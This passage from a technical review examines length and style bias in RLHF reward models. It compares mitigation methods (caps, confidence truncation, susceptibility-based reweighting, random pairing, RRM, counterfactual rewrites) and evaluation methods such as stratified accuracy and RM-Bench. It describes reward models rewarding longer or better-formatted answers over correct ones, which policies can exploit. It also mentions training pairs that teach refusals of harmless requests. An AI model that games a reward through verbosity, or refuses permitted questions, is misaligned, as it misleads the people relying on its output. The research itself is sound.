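| AIME 2024 | 6.7 | 23.5 | 44.3 |
| AIME 2025 | 7.2 | 20.4 | 32.5 |
| LiveCodeBench v3 (coding) | 20.0 | 18.8 | 29.5 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 81.7 | 82.0 | 85.6 |
| AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length (chat) | 21.8 | 43.3 | 40.9 |

DPO raised the mathematics scores well above those of the SFT model. The loss that Ettinger and colleagues describe is relative to DPO without length control, which the table doesn't include. The table therefore shows that a length-controlled model can improve a great deal during reinforcement learning, but not how much of that improvement is due to the cap.

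For the smaller model, they conjecture that the explanation is the 8,000-token limit on responses during reinforcement learning, since a policy that says more per token can fit more useful work within it. This is plausible because a wordy policy may run out of room before it reaches an answer. But they also tried a 16,000-token limit and saw little effect on evaluation scores. If the limit were the problem, doubling it should have helped, unless they ran that test only from a checkpoint that already gave brief responses. The two starting checkpoints may also have differed in learning rate or dataset size, since the search covered both. The evidence supports capping as a reasonable choice for a chat model more strongly than it supports any one explanation of why it worked.

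### Removing the pairs a reward model finds easy

A cap on the length gap applies regardless of what the responses contain. Singhal and colleagues instead tried to identify the pairs responsible for length bias from the reward model's behaviour. They trained a reward model for five passes and recorded its confidence in each training pair, measured as the reward of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one. They averaged this over all passes except the first, which they considered too noisy.

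Most pairs had a mean confidence near zero, so the model had learned little from them. When Singhal and colleagues grouped the pairs by confidence, length heuristic accuracy rose steadily with confidence. The longer response had usually won in pairs the model got confidently right, while the shorter one had usually won in pairs it got confidently wrong. They suspected that a small set of easy pairs, in which length predicts the label, had an outsized effect on training.

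Singhal and colleagues' remedy, confidence-based truncation, trains a new reward model on about half of the data. They describe the kept pairs as those with low confidence, but this is somewhat unclear because their formula requires a confidence below one threshold and above a higher one. The correlations are Pearson correlations within a prompt, as before.

| Dataset | Accuracy, all pairs | Accuracy, truncated | Reward-length correlation, all pairs | Reward-length correlation, truncated |
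|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 61.5% | 58.8% | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| Stack | 70% | 59.5% | 0.55 | 0.31 |
| RLCD | 80% | 77.2% | 0.67 | 0.57 |

The correlation hardly moved on WebGPT and fell only a little on RLCD. On Stack it fell by almost half, but accuracy fell to 59.5%, about what one gets by always choosing the longer answer. Some of the lost accuracy may come from halving the data, but the comparison includes no model trained on a random half, so one can't tell how much.

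The method's weakness is that truncation removes pairs whether the reward model is confident because one response is longer or because one is plainly better. Results from two variants on RLCD are consistent with this. When Singhal and colleagues removed the pairs in the middle of the confidence range, the pattern of confidence over the remaining pairs kept its shape. When they removed the easiest pairs, the model's confidence collapsed towards zero, much as it had on WebGPT, the dataset with the strongest length bias. The model apparently learned something besides length from RLCD's easy pairs.

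### Weighting pairs by their measured effect

In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) estimate how each pair affects a model's bias, then reweight the data accordingly. Their starting reward model, based on Gemma 2 9B, was trained on 74,508 pairs from the second version of Skywork's dataset. They measure its bias with RM-Bench, which varies the length and formatting of right and wrong answers. The model labelled 87.6% of pairs correctly on the Easy split, where the right answer is longer or more heavily formatted, but only 42.4% on the Hard split, where the wrong answer is. It had learned a strong preference for style, even though rejected responses in the Skywork dataset are longer on average.

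To find the pairs responsible, Wang and colleagues generate several hundred slightly altered versions of the trained model. They do this by running further training steps with random noise, while a penalty keeps the weights close to where they began. For each version, they record the loss on every training pair and on each split of RM-Bench. The "susceptibility" of a split's loss $\phi$ to training pair $j$ is then

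$$\hat\chi_j(\phi) = -\operatorname{Cov}\big[\phi,\; \ell_j - L\big]$$

where $\ell_j$ is the loss on pair $j$ and $L$ is the average loss over the training data. Suppose that the versions with an unusually low loss on pair $j$ also tend to have a low loss on the Hard split. The covariance is positive and the susceptibility negative, which means that giving the pair more weight should lower the Hard loss. Nothing in the formula refers to length. A pair counts as harmful if learning it goes together with relying on style.

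Next, they specify how they want the losses to change. Their main target is (2, −1, −2) for the Easy, Normal and Hard splits. It deliberately asks for a worse result on Easy, since a model that stops using length must lose the help that length gave it there. A matrix calculation (the pseudo-inverse) finds the smallest set of changes $s_j$, measured by their sum of squares, that should produce this shift to a first approximation. The weight of each pair is

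$$\rho_j = 1 + \alpha s_j$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the intervention. Wang and colleagues chose $\alpha = 250$ and the target itself after trying a range of values. Finally, they train a new reward model in which each pair's loss counts $\rho_j$ times.

The weight is negative for 5.3% of pairs. Wang and colleagues swap the chosen and rejected responses in these pairs and use the weight without its minus sign. This goes further than down-weighting, because it trains the model on the reverse of some human or model judgements.

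### Patterning compared with length alone

Of the surface features, the word gap correlates most strongly with the weights, but the correlation is only −0.228. To check whether all the computation is necessary, Wang and colleagues tried reweighting based on the word gap alone. The table gives accuracy in percent, including on RewardBench 2, a more general benchmark that they did not use to compute the weights. The version with 15 targets has a separate target for each split in each of five subject areas.

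| Training data | RM-Bench Easy | RM-Bench Normal | RM-Bench Hard | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original (mean of 5 runs) | 87.6 | 70.6 | 42.4 | 77.4 |
| Patterned, 3 targets (mean of 5 runs) | 73.6 | 69.1 | 56.6 | 76.0 |
| Patterned, 15 targets (mean of 5 runs) | 82.0 | 71.2 | 52.6 | 73.1 |
| Original (single run) | 87.6 | 70.0 | 42.0 | 74.0 |
| Patterned, 3 targets (single run) | 74.0 | 68.7 | 54.3 | 72.5 |
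| Reweighted by length only (single run) | 46.3 | 66.7 | 72.0 | 64.6 |

With three targets, patterning raised Hard accuracy by 14.2 points and lowered Easy accuracy by 14.0. Accuracy on the Normal split, where both answers have the same style, fell by 1.5 points, so the average over the splits barely changed. The new model relies much less on style, but it is no better at telling right answers from wrong ones when their styles match. With 15 targets, the average over the splits rose by 1.7 points, but the RewardBench 2 score fell by 4.3 points.

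These figures probably overstate how well the method works, because neither benchmark is fully independent. RM-Bench supplies both the target and the main test, and Wang and colleagues consulted RewardBench 2 when they chose their settings. The method also takes a lot of computation. Estimating the susceptibilities took about 2,000 hours on Nvidia B200 processors, before any retraining. The weights can be reused on other models to some extent. Those computed for the 9-billion-parameter model raised Hard accuracy by 16.0 points on a smaller Gemma model and 13.6 points on a larger one, but by only 2.8 points on Llama 3.1 8B. This suggests that a pair's influence on length bias depends partly on the model.

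Reweighting by length alone overcorrected. Hard accuracy rose to 72.0%, but Easy accuracy fell to 46.3%, so the model now did worse when the right answer was the longer or more formatted one. In the same single-run comparison, RewardBench 2 accuracy fell by 9.4 points with length reweighting and by 1.5 points with patterning.

How much this says against a simple length rule depends on how the researchers built it. Let $\zeta_j$ be a pair's word gap in standard deviations from the mean. For pairs within one standard deviation, the weight was

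$$\rho_j^{\text{len}} = \bar\rho - \frac{\sigma_\rho}{|r|}\,\zeta_j \approx 0.97 - 2.47\,\zeta_j$$

where $\bar\rho = 0.966$ and $\sigma_\rho = 0.563$ are the mean and standard deviation of the patterning weights, and $r = -0.228$ is their correlation with the word gap. All other pairs kept a weight of 1. A pair one standard deviation above the mean gap gets a weight of about −1.5, so the model trains on its reversed label with extra force. A pair one standard deviation below gets 3.4. The sign already flips at 0.39 standard deviations.

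The length-only rule is drastic, about 19 times as steep as the trend in the patterning weights, which are only about 0.13 ($|r|\,\sigma_\rho$) lower on average for each standard deviation increase in the word gap. A slope of $\sigma_\rho$, or 0.56, would have been a more natural match and would not have reversed any labels within the same range. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not tune this baseline and that a different slope might give a stable trade-off. Their result rules out one crude version of length reweighting, but it doesn't show that patterning would beat a well-tuned one.

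The version with 15 targets is better evidence that the weights capture more than length. Its weights have almost no correlation with the word gap, yet it raised Hard accuracy by 10.2 points. But it also reversed the labels of 18.1% of the pairs, which may help explain its losses on RewardBench 2.

### When the longer response deserves to win

The largest side effect of the three-target version was on harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to kill an enemy in a video game, where the right response is to answer rather than refuse. Accuracy on the Easy split for these requests fell from 96.3% to 52.2%.

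Wang and colleagues traced much of this to 2,112 training pairs in which the rejected response is a refusal and the chosen response has more than twice as many words. These pairs had an average weight of 0.27, and more than a quarter had negative weights, so the new model was learning to prefer some of the refusals. Other pairs with a similar difference in length averaged 0.56, so length accounts for about 60% of the reduction in weight, and the rest is specific to refusals.

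When the researchers reset the weights of these 2,112 pairs to 1 and retrained, the loss on the Easy split for such requests shrank from 44.1 points to 13.3. The overall gain on Hard remained, at 14.6 points. A full answer to a harmless question is bound to be longer than a one-line refusal, and the longer response in these pairs deserved to win. Capping the length gap in safety data would discard many of the same pairs. Olmo 3's filter should keep most of them because it covers only chat and multi-turn conversations.

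## Can pairs be written so that length and quality vary separately?

Subsampling, caps and truncation all shrink the dataset. Researchers can instead add pairs that the dataset lacks, especially ones in which a much shorter response wins. In the invented dataset of 1,000 pairs, subsampling every bin to an even split discards 240 pairs and leaves 760. Adding 240 pairs of the rarer kinds also balances every bin, and it increases the total to 1,240. In 160 of the new pairs, the chosen response would be much shorter than the rejected one. Repeating existing pairs would balance the counts too, but new pairs can also give the reward model new information.

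The new pairs need labels, and asking people for them is slow and expensive. Researchers have therefore looked for pairs whose labels follow from how they were made. One option is to compare a response with an answer to some other prompt. Another is to have a language model write counterfactual pairs, in which one property, such as length, changes while the rest stays fixed. (Cai and colleagues, at ICLR 2026, use augmentation differently, with pairs whose prompts carry length instructions.)

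### Random pairing

Singhal and colleagues add 25% more data by making new pairs from existing responses. For each new pair, they label the response that lost its original comparison as chosen, and a response that won under a different, randomly selected prompt as rejected. If the prompt is about cooking rice, for example, a mediocre answer about rice is preferred to an excellent answer about tax returns. They report similar patterns with 50% more data.

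| Dataset | Accuracy, original pairs | Accuracy, with random pairs | Reward-length correlation, original pairs | Reward-length correlation, with random pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 61.5% | 62.5% | 0.72 | 0.35 |
| Stack | 70% | 72.6% | 0.55 | 0.37 |
| RLCD | 80% | 80% | 0.67 | 0.43 |

The correlations are again Pearson correlations within a prompt. Of the changes to reward model training that Singhal and colleagues compare, only this one did not reduce accuracy, but its effect on policies was inconsistent.

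They remark that random pairing does not target length as such, but the way they build the pairs does work against length bias. Suppose that chosen responses are $m$ tokens longer than rejected ones on average. In a random pair, a former loser is chosen over a former winner, so the chosen response is on average $m$ tokens shorter. With 25% more data, the mean gap becomes

$$\frac{m - 0.25\,m}{1.25} = 0.6\,m$$

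In the invented dataset, the mean gap would fall from 44.4 tokens to 26.6, and the artificial reward model $R = w \cdot \text{length}$ would start training with 40% less pull towards longer responses.

When Singhal and colleagues plotted the reward model's confidence on WebGPT, the random pairs formed a separate group that the model labelled correctly with high confidence. These pairs had evidently also taught it to check whether a response fits its prompt. That alone could lower the correlation between length and reward, even if the reward per token stayed the same. The experiment doesn't show how much of the drop comes from this and how much from a lower reward per token.

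### Ties between irrelevant responses

*RRM* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024, a different group from the one that built Skywork's dataset) develops random pairing into a fuller method. It distinguishes contextual signals, which depend on the prompt, from artifacts such as length, bold type or a stock opening phrase, which are visible in the responses alone. Responses to other prompts help to separate the two because they can be long and well formatted but still useless for the prompt at hand.

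The method shuffles the dataset twice, so that each prompt comes with its own two responses and four from other prompts. These six responses form 15 possible pairs:

- One is the original pair, which keeps its label.
- Eight contain one response to the prompt and one to another prompt. The response to the prompt wins, even if it lost its original comparison.
- Six contain two responses to other prompts. These count as ties, with a target probability of one half.

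Unlike the random pairs of Singhal and colleagues, the eight mixed pairs take both their preferred and their rejected responses equally from former winners and losers. For a length gap of any given size, the preferred response is therefore as likely to be the longer one as the shorter one. Apart from chance variation, these pairs are length-balanced in the strict sense.

The ties discourage a length preference more directly. If $d$ is the difference in reward between two tied responses, the Bradley–Terry loss is

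$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\log\sigma(d) - \tfrac{1}{2}\log\sigma(-d) = \log\big(2\cosh(d/2)\big)$$

This is smallest at $d = 0$, so training penalises a reward model for rating one irrelevant response above another because it is longer. (The model that Liu, Xiong and colleagues train reads both responses together and predicts which is better, but the target of one half has the same purpose.)

They start with 700,000 pairs from eight public sources and train an ordinary reward model based on Gemma 2 9B. The method could produce 14 new pairs for every original one, but many would be too easy to be useful. So they run the ordinary model on a random half of the new pairs and keep those where its predicted probability is off by at least 0.2. Adding these to the original pairs gives 2.4 million in total.

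In the original data, the longer response wins about 60% of the time. The augmented data is much closer to balance, and its chosen responses are slightly shorter on average than the rejected ones. The filter probably explains this, since a model biased toward length makes most of its mistakes where the irrelevant response is longer.

| RewardBench category | Ordinary reward model | With augmented data |
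|---|---|---|
| Chat | 97.8% | 96.5% |
| Chat Hard | 51.5% | 65.6% |
| Safety | 78.5% | 83.9% |
| Reasoning | 94.6% | 90.6% |
| Average | 80.6% | 84.2% |

The biggest gain is on Chat Hard, where the ordinary model did little better than chance. The Reasoning score fell by four points. Liu, Xiong and colleagues suggest that artifacts matter less in mathematics and code, which would explain a lack of improvement in Reasoning but not the drop.

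Policies selected or trained with the new reward model wrote shorter answers without losing quality. With best-of-64 sampling, mean length fell from 2,992 to 1,770 characters, while the win rate against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 57.6% to 63.0%. With DPO, length fell from 2,416 to 1,723 characters and the win rate rose from 41.1% to 43.3%. Leaving out the ties changed almost nothing (the DPO policy averaged 1,722 characters), so the mixed pairs seem to account for most of the effect. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) also reports that this kind of augmentation works.

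The new reward model trained on more than three times as many examples as the ordinary one, which could explain some of its advantage. However, Liu, Xiong and colleagues found that one pass over the data worked best, so extra training on the original pairs would probably not have achieved the same result.

More seriously, the method treats everything that doesn't depend on the prompt as an artifact. Two irrelevant responses tie even if one is safe and the other dangerous, and an unsafe response that lost its original comparison can become the chosen response in a mixed pair. Liu, Xiong and colleagues acknowledge this and propose filtering the new pairs with a safety model.

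Random pairing also adds no new comparisons between two relevant responses, and the longer response still wins 60% of the original pairs. A reward model could therefore learn to check relevance first and then prefer the longer response. Since a trained policy nearly always stays on topic, most of its rewards would then depend on length. The policies' shorter responses suggest that the model did not simply learn this rule, but nothing in the data rules it out.

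### Rewriting a response

Closing that loophole requires pairs in which both responses answer the prompt and length and quality vary separately. Kim, Oh and Lee (2026) have a language model write such pairs in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*. As an invented example, suppose someone asks why they should rinse rice before cooking it, and answer A is preferred to answer B in the original data.

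| Answer | Text | Words |
|---|---|---|
| A (original, chosen) | Great question! Many cooks recommend rinsing rice, and there is a good reason for it. Rinsing washes loose starch off the grains. With less starch on the surface, the grains stick together less. So if you want rice that is less sticky, rinsing it first will help. | 47 |
| B (original, rejected) | Rinsing removes loose starch, so the grains stick together less. It also removes dust. | 14 |
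| A′ (content of A, length of B) | Rinsing rice washes loose starch off the grains, which makes them stick together less. | 14 |
| A″ (length of A, worse content) | Great question! Many cooks recommend rinsing rice, and there is a good reason for it. Rinsing adds extra starch to the grains. With more starch on the surface, the grains stick together less. So if you want rice that is less sticky, rinsing it first will help. | 47 |

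Responses A and A′ have the same content but different lengths. If a reward model scores A above another response, B, but scores B above A′, its original preference for A was probably due to length. The new training pair contains A′ and B, with B as the chosen response. A second pair contains A and A″, which have the same length but different content, with A as the chosen response. The reward model can't use length to get either pair right.

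### From 50,000 pairs to 412,286

Kim and colleagues use a collection of 699,000 preference pairs, apparently the same one that Liu, Xiong and colleagues used. They divide response lengths into five bins, with boundaries at 41, 98, 204 and 377 tokens, and treat responses in the same bin as equally long. They select pairs in which the chosen response falls one to three bins above the rejected one. This gives 225,358 pairs, from which they draw 50,000 at random.

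GPT-4o-mini then rewrites the responses. To change length but not content, it adds or removes filler sentences, redundant phrases and repetition, paraphrases or summarises the text, or changes its format. To change content but not length, it removes details, elaborates on points, replaces facts with others of the same type, or turns figurative language into literal statements or vice versa. This produces about 474,000 rewrites that change length and 471,000 that change content.

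Token counts show whether a rewrite is in the right length bin. To check content, Kim and colleagues train a classifier to judge whether two responses mean the same thing. It removes under half a percent of the rewrites that should preserve content and about 1% of those that should change it. This check is limited because the classifier was trained on these same rewrites, with labels taken from the type of edit GPT-4o-mini had been told to make, according to an extended version of the paper (Kim, Oh and Lee, 2025). It may therefore have learned to recognise which type of instruction GPT-4o-mini was given, without judging whether the rewrite followed it. Kim and colleagues report no check by human readers.

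Kim and colleagues set aside the original labels and score all responses, including the length-changing rewrites, with a reference reward model. They compare each rewritten response with the original response it was rewritten to match in length. If more than half of these comparisons reverse the model's original preference, they classify the pair as length-biased. They classified 23,651 of 49,861 pairs (47%) this way. For most pairs, either nearly all the rewrites reversed the preference or almost none did.

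The final training set contains 198,778 comparisons in which the preference flipped and 213,699 in which the original response beats a same-length rewrite. Removing duplicates leaves 412,286. Kim and colleagues' description of the training set does not include the original pairs, so the counterfactual pairs seem to have replaced them in this experiment.

### What the reward models learned

Kim and colleagues train three reward models on these pairs. One starts from OpenLLaMA-3B, an open language model with 3 billion parameters. The other two start from an existing reward model built on OpenLLaMA-3B. For one of these, the researchers update all the weights, and for the other they use LoRA, which trains only a small number of added weights. They compare all three with the existing reward model and with ODIN, an architecture that predicts quality and length separately.

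The last column of the table gives accuracy on human comparisons from Chatbot Arena in which the winner was at least two length bins shorter than the loser.

| Reward model | RewardBench | RewardBench 2 | Chatbot Arena, shorter response won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing reward model | 48.6% | 29.3% | 24.9% |
| ODIN | 49.6% | 21.9% | 46.3% |
| Existing model, counterfactual pairs (LoRA) | 49.7% | 28.8% | 24.8% |
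| Existing model, counterfactual pairs (all weights) | 50.6% | 27.6% | 49.3% |
| OpenLLaMA-3B, counterfactual pairs | 48.6% | 27.8% | 50.8% |
| Random guessing | 50% | 25% | 50% |

(Kim and colleagues give the existing model's RewardBench 2 average as 25.0%, but its five category scores average 29.3%.)

The existing model chose the longer, losing response in three out of four Chatbot Arena pairs, and updating all the weights doubled accuracy to 50%. On RewardBench, the same training lowered accuracy on Chat from 71.8% to 49.1% and raised it on Safety from 33.4% to 52.9%, and all four categories ended up between 49% and 53%. Random guessing would produce about the same scores on both tests, though Kim and colleagues describe the RewardBench results as more balanced and conclude that their method reduces length bias without harming general performance. The new models have largely stopped preferring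 long responses, but these tests give little evidence that they judge content instead.

The results for the policies are more encouraging. Kim and colleagues trained them with PPO from the same SFT model and compared their answers with those of Llama 2 7B Chat. The length-controlled win rate uses regression to adjust for differences in length.

| Policy | Win rate | Length-controlled win rate | Mean length |
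|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 25.7% | 17.0% | 2,061 |
| PPO, existing reward model | 28.5% | 19.0% | 2,048 |
| PPO, ODIN | 11.3% | 12.2% | 1,026 |
| PPO, counterfactual pairs (two reward models) | 30.7% and 32.6% | 36.1% and 37.2% | 1,072 and 1,118 |

The counterfactual policies wrote answers about half as long as those of the ordinary PPO policy and still won slightly more often, even without the length adjustment. They also led against two newer Llama models, though by smaller margins. (The paper's main table and its appendix disagree about which of the two policies had which result. The lengths are probably in characters, since the SFT model trained on sequences of at most 512 tokens.)

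A purely random reward would be unlikely to produce such gains, so the reward models probably learned something useful. It's harder to say whether the counterfactual design was responsible, because Kim and colleagues did not train a reward model on the original versions of the 50,000 pairs or on as many ordinary pairs, and did not test random pairing.

It is also unclear why length-matched pairs would remove a length preference that a model already has. In the artificial reward model $R = w \cdot \text{length}$, a pair with no length gap has no effect on $w$. Such pairs can train a new model on content without giving it a length preference, but they don't directly correct an existing one. When Kim and colleagues updated all the weights, the old preference may have disappeared because training overwrote much of what the model had learned, or because responses in the same bin can still differ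 by more than 100 tokens. The LoRA model changed much less and kept its length preference. Adding A and A′ to the training data as a tie would target the preference more directly, but Kim and colleagues exclude ties.

### What else a rewrite changes

Shortening an answer can remove content that matters. If A′ in the rice example said only that rinsing makes rice less sticky, it would lose the explanation about starch. B could then win because A′ had become worse, and the flip would not be evidence of length bias in the original comparison. B would still be the better answer in the new pair, so the pair could be used for training, but the 47% figure would overstate how many preferences were due to length.

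The opposite case does more damage. Suppose annotators preferred A for its content and A′ preserves all of it. Then A′ should beat B, but if the reference model's preference flips to B, the new label makes B the winner. By using these labels, Kim and colleagues trust the reference model's judgment of equal-length responses more than the original labels. They identify this model as OpenLLaMA-3B, which is also the name of the base language model. They don't explain how it learned to score responses or report its accuracy.

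Some rewrites may also be mislabeled. Kim and colleagues always label the original as better than a same-length rewrite, but one of their edits is elaboration, which can improve an answer. In their example about a musician, the elaborated version names two hit songs that the original leaves out. The label is easier to defend for another rewrite, which says he has retired although the original describes him as still active.

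Rewriting an answer to change its length can also change its format and tone. GPT-4o-mini turned the answer about the musician into a bulleted list in one version and added phrases such as "it's worth mentioning" in another. A reward model trained on such rewrites may learn about formatting or politeness when the researchers meant to teach it about length.

The rewriting model's style could be an even easier shortcut. In both kinds of training pair that Kim and colleagues describe in detail, the chosen response is an original and the rejected one is a rewrite by GPT-4o-mini. A reward model could label these pairs correctly by rejecting whichever response has GPT-4o-mini's style. That would fit the near-chance results on RewardBench, where this shortcut would not help, but Kim and colleagues did not test whether this happens. Having the same model rewrite both responses in a pair would make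 the shortcut much less useful.

Generation also costs money, though Kim and colleagues do not say how much they spent. GPT-4o-mini wrote about 945,000 rewrites for 50,000 pairs, or 19 per pair, and fewer than half ended up in the training data. Treating all 225,358 eligible pairs the same way would take about 4.3 million rewrites. Random pairing needs no new text, only more training. Developers who only want to fill underrepresented bins could manage with far fewer rewrites. The invented dataset of 1,000 pairs needs only 240 new pairs, few enough for people to check each rewrite and its label.

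## How is a reward model tested for length bias?

Developers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy on held-out preference pairs, which is the share of pairs where the model gives the chosen response the higher reward. If longer responses tend to be chosen in those pairs too, part of that accuracy can come from length alone. Tests for length bias therefore split the pairs by length, hold length constant, or deliberately vary it.

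### A scorer that only counts tokens

A scorer that ignores the prompt and uses the response's token count as its reward would score 100% on pairs where the longer response was chosen and 0% on pairs where the shorter one was. Its overall accuracy would equal the test set's length heuristic accuracy, which is 55.7% on WebGPT. On a test set with equal numbers of both kinds of pairs, it would score 50%, the same as random guessing.

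A real reward model's overall accuracy $A$ also averages over the two kinds of pair. If a share $p$ of the test pairs is longer-chosen, and the model's accuracy is $a_L$ on longer-chosen and $a_S$ on shorter-chosen pairs, then (leaving out pairs of equal length)

$$A = p\,a_L + (1-p)\,a_S$$

The WebGPT reward model of Singhal and colleagues had an overall accuracy of 61.5%. With $p = 0.557$, its accuracy could be 61.5% on both longer-chosen and shorter-chosen pairs, 80% on longer-chosen and 38% on shorter-chosen pairs, or 90% and 26% respectively. Overall accuracy therefore can't show whether a model ignores length or usually picks the longer response.

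In *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025) trained a standard reward model on WebGPT. Its overall accuracy was 62.2%, but it was correct on 80.6% of pairs where the chosen response was longer and only 35.8% of pairs where it was shorter.

### Stratified accuracy

Reporting the two accuracies separately requires only a token count for each response in the existing data. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (Zhao, Cai and colleagues, 2026) uses this stratified accuracy to evaluate its training method, FiMi-RM. FiMi-RM fits a small network that predicts reward from length alone, then trains the reward model to match the preference labels while keeping its rewards uncorrelated with that prediction. The paper compares FiMi-RM with a standard reward model, a penalty proportional to length, and the ODIN architecture.

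The test set has about 5,000 pairs from Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless conversations. In 58% of the pairs, the chosen response is the longer one (longer-chosen). The last column of the table is the accuracy on longer-chosen pairs minus the accuracy on shorter-chosen pairs.

| Base model | Reward model | All pairs | Longer-chosen | Shorter-chosen | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
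| Qwen2.5 7B | Standard | 70.1% | 80.7% | 56.9% | 23.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Length penalty | 70.5% | 79.8% | 59.0% | 20.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | ODIN | 70.1% | 78.6% | 59.5% | 19.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | FiMi-RM | 69.8% | 73.6% | 65.7% | 7.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Standard | 66.4% | 80.9% | 47.6% | 33.2 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Length penalty | 67.3% | 79.4% | 51.8% | 27.6 |
| Gemma 2 9B | ODIN | 67.8% | 76.8% | 56.7% | 20.1 |
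| Gemma 2 9B | FiMi-RM | 67.3% | 69.1% | 66.4% | 2.7 |

In the column for all pairs, the four Qwen models score nearly the same, and FiMi-RM comes last. The other columns show that FiMi-RM relies on length much less than the rest. If half of the test pairs had been longer-chosen, it would have come first with 69.7% and the standard model last with 68.8%. These differences are too small to settle which model is best, but the ranking depends on the mix of pairs in the test set. Zhao and colleagues likewise note that a biased model can raise its overall accuracy by doing well on the longer-chosen majority.

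The model's lower accuracy on pairs where the chosen response is longer is probably partly because it has stopped favouring longer responses. But the figures would look similar if it had also stopped recognising useful detail.

A reward model without length bias can still have different accuracy on pairs where annotators chose the longer response and pairs where they chose the shorter one. Suppose the longer response is better in 600 of 1,000 pairs, and annotators choose the worse response by mistake a fifth of the time. They choose the longer response in 560 pairs, 480 of them correctly, and the shorter response in 440 pairs, 320 of them correctly. A model that always prefers the better response would agree with 86% of the longer-chosen labels but only 73% of the shorter-chosen ones. The 13-point difference arises because a larger share of the shorter-chosen labels are mistakes.

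Splitting the pairs in two also ignores the size of the length gap. A preference for length has little effect when the responses differ by 10 tokens, so a test set full of small gaps can make a biased model look almost neutral. Kim and colleagues' Chatbot Arena test avoids this by including only pairs with a large gap.

A reward model's length preference can also vary with how long the responses are. When Zhao and colleagues fitted the relation between length and reward in a standard model, reward rose almost linearly up to about 100 tokens, then flattened and in some cases fell slightly. A test made up of long answers could miss such a bias, while one made up of short answers would make it seem to apply across a wider range of lengths than it does. Plotting the mean reward in narrow length bins shows the lengths at which the preference occurs, though differences in quality between long and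 short answers also affect the plot.

### Pairs of nearly equal length

Accuracy on length-matched pairs measures how well a reward model judges responses when it can't rely on length, but not whether the model has a length bias. Suppose a model's reward is $q(x,y) + w \cdot \text{length}$, where $q$ is its estimate of quality and $w$ is the weight it gives to length. The length term cancels when both responses are equally long, so the model's accuracy on these pairs is the same whatever the value of $w$.

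Accuracy on matched pairs is more informative when compared with stratified accuracy. If a model labels 70% of matched pairs correctly but only 45% of pairs in which a much shorter response won, it can probably judge content, but length overrides that judgement. If it labels only 52% of matched pairs correctly, it may be using little besides length. This comparison assumes that both sets of pairs are about equally difficult, which the tester should check, for instance by having people relabel a sample.

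In ordinary data, few pairs are exactly equal in length, so the tester has to allow some difference. With a tolerance of 10%, the chosen response could still be slightly longer in most pairs. The tester can check for this by running the token-counting scorer on the matched set. It should score about 50% if the chosen response is longer about as often as it is shorter.

To test reward models on long answers, Huang, He and colleagues (2026) wrote closely matched pairs for *Long-form RewardBench*. They had Gemini 2.5 respond to 100 instructions at eight lengths, from 1,000 to 8,000 tokens. They then inserted a false statement or harmful phrase to make the rejected response, and a similar but correct or harmless passage at the same point to make the chosen one, so the two versions share nearly all their wording. This produced 7,200 pairs.

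A Skywork classifier, which outputs a reward directly, did about equally well on short and long responses, but it found errors more easily near the end. GPT-4o, as a judge, became less accurate as responses grew longer, and it missed errors in the middle more often than at either end. The experiment measures whether a model can find a mistake in a long text. A model could do this well and still prefer long texts, because the test never compares responses of clearly different lengths.

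### The same answer in several styles

One can test whether length overrides correctness by writing a right and a wrong answer at several lengths and comparing each right version with each wrong one. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the problem with three short explanations of Schrödinger's cat. The reward model URM-LLaMa-3-8B gave a correct explanation a reward of 4.48. Replacing "superposition" with "entanglement" made the explanation wrong but lowered the reward by only 0.01, to 4.47. Adding a clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics to the wrong version raised its reward by 0.19, to 4.66, which is above the reward for the correct explanation.

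Their benchmark covers chat, mathematics, code and safety. GPT-4o wrote most of the original answers, which are detailed and use Markdown formatting such as headings and lists. For chat, the researchers prompted GPT-4o to add factual errors to the correct answers. For mathematics and code, they sampled several answers and picked one that passed an automatic check and one that failed. GPT-4o removed the Markdown to make a plain detailed version, then summarised that to make a concise one.

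Each prompt thus has three right and three wrong answers, which form nine pairs. The researchers sort these into three levels of difficulty:

| | Wrong answer: concise | Wrong answer: detailed | Wrong answer: detailed with Markdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Right answer: concise** | Normal | Hard | Hard |
| **Right answer: detailed** | Easy | Normal | Hard |
| **Right answer: detailed with Markdown** | Easy | Easy | Normal |

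The accuracies at these three levels can be converted into a rough estimate of how much reward a model gives for style. Suppose that, when styles match, the right answer's reward minus the wrong answer's follows a normal distribution with mean $m$ and a standard deviation of 1. Suppose too that the more elaborate style adds a fixed bonus $s$. With $\Phi$ as the cumulative normal distribution, the expected accuracies are

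$$\text{Easy} = \Phi(m+s), \qquad \text{Normal} = \Phi(m), \qquad \text{Hard} = \Phi(m-s)$$

and so

$$s = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[\Phi^{-1}(\text{Easy}) - \Phi^{-1}(\text{Hard})\big]$$

The next table applies this to four of the models that Liu, Yao and colleagues tested in 2024. The first three columns of figures are theirs, and the last two are calculated from the formulas.

| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Margin for being right ($m$) | Bonus for style ($s$) |
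|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 81.0% | 71.4% | 56.1% | 0.57 | 0.36 |
| BTRM_Qwen2_7b_0613 | 90.7% | 69.7% | 34.5% | 0.52 | 0.86 |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 57.5% | 67.6% | 69.4% | 0.46 | −0.16 |

The Skywork model had the highest average score at the time, but its bonus for style is about as large as its average margin for correctness. The Qwen-based model's bonus is considerably larger. SOLAR, a language model trained with DPO and scored by its implicit reward, does slightly better on Hard than on Easy, which suggests a mild preference for plainer answers.

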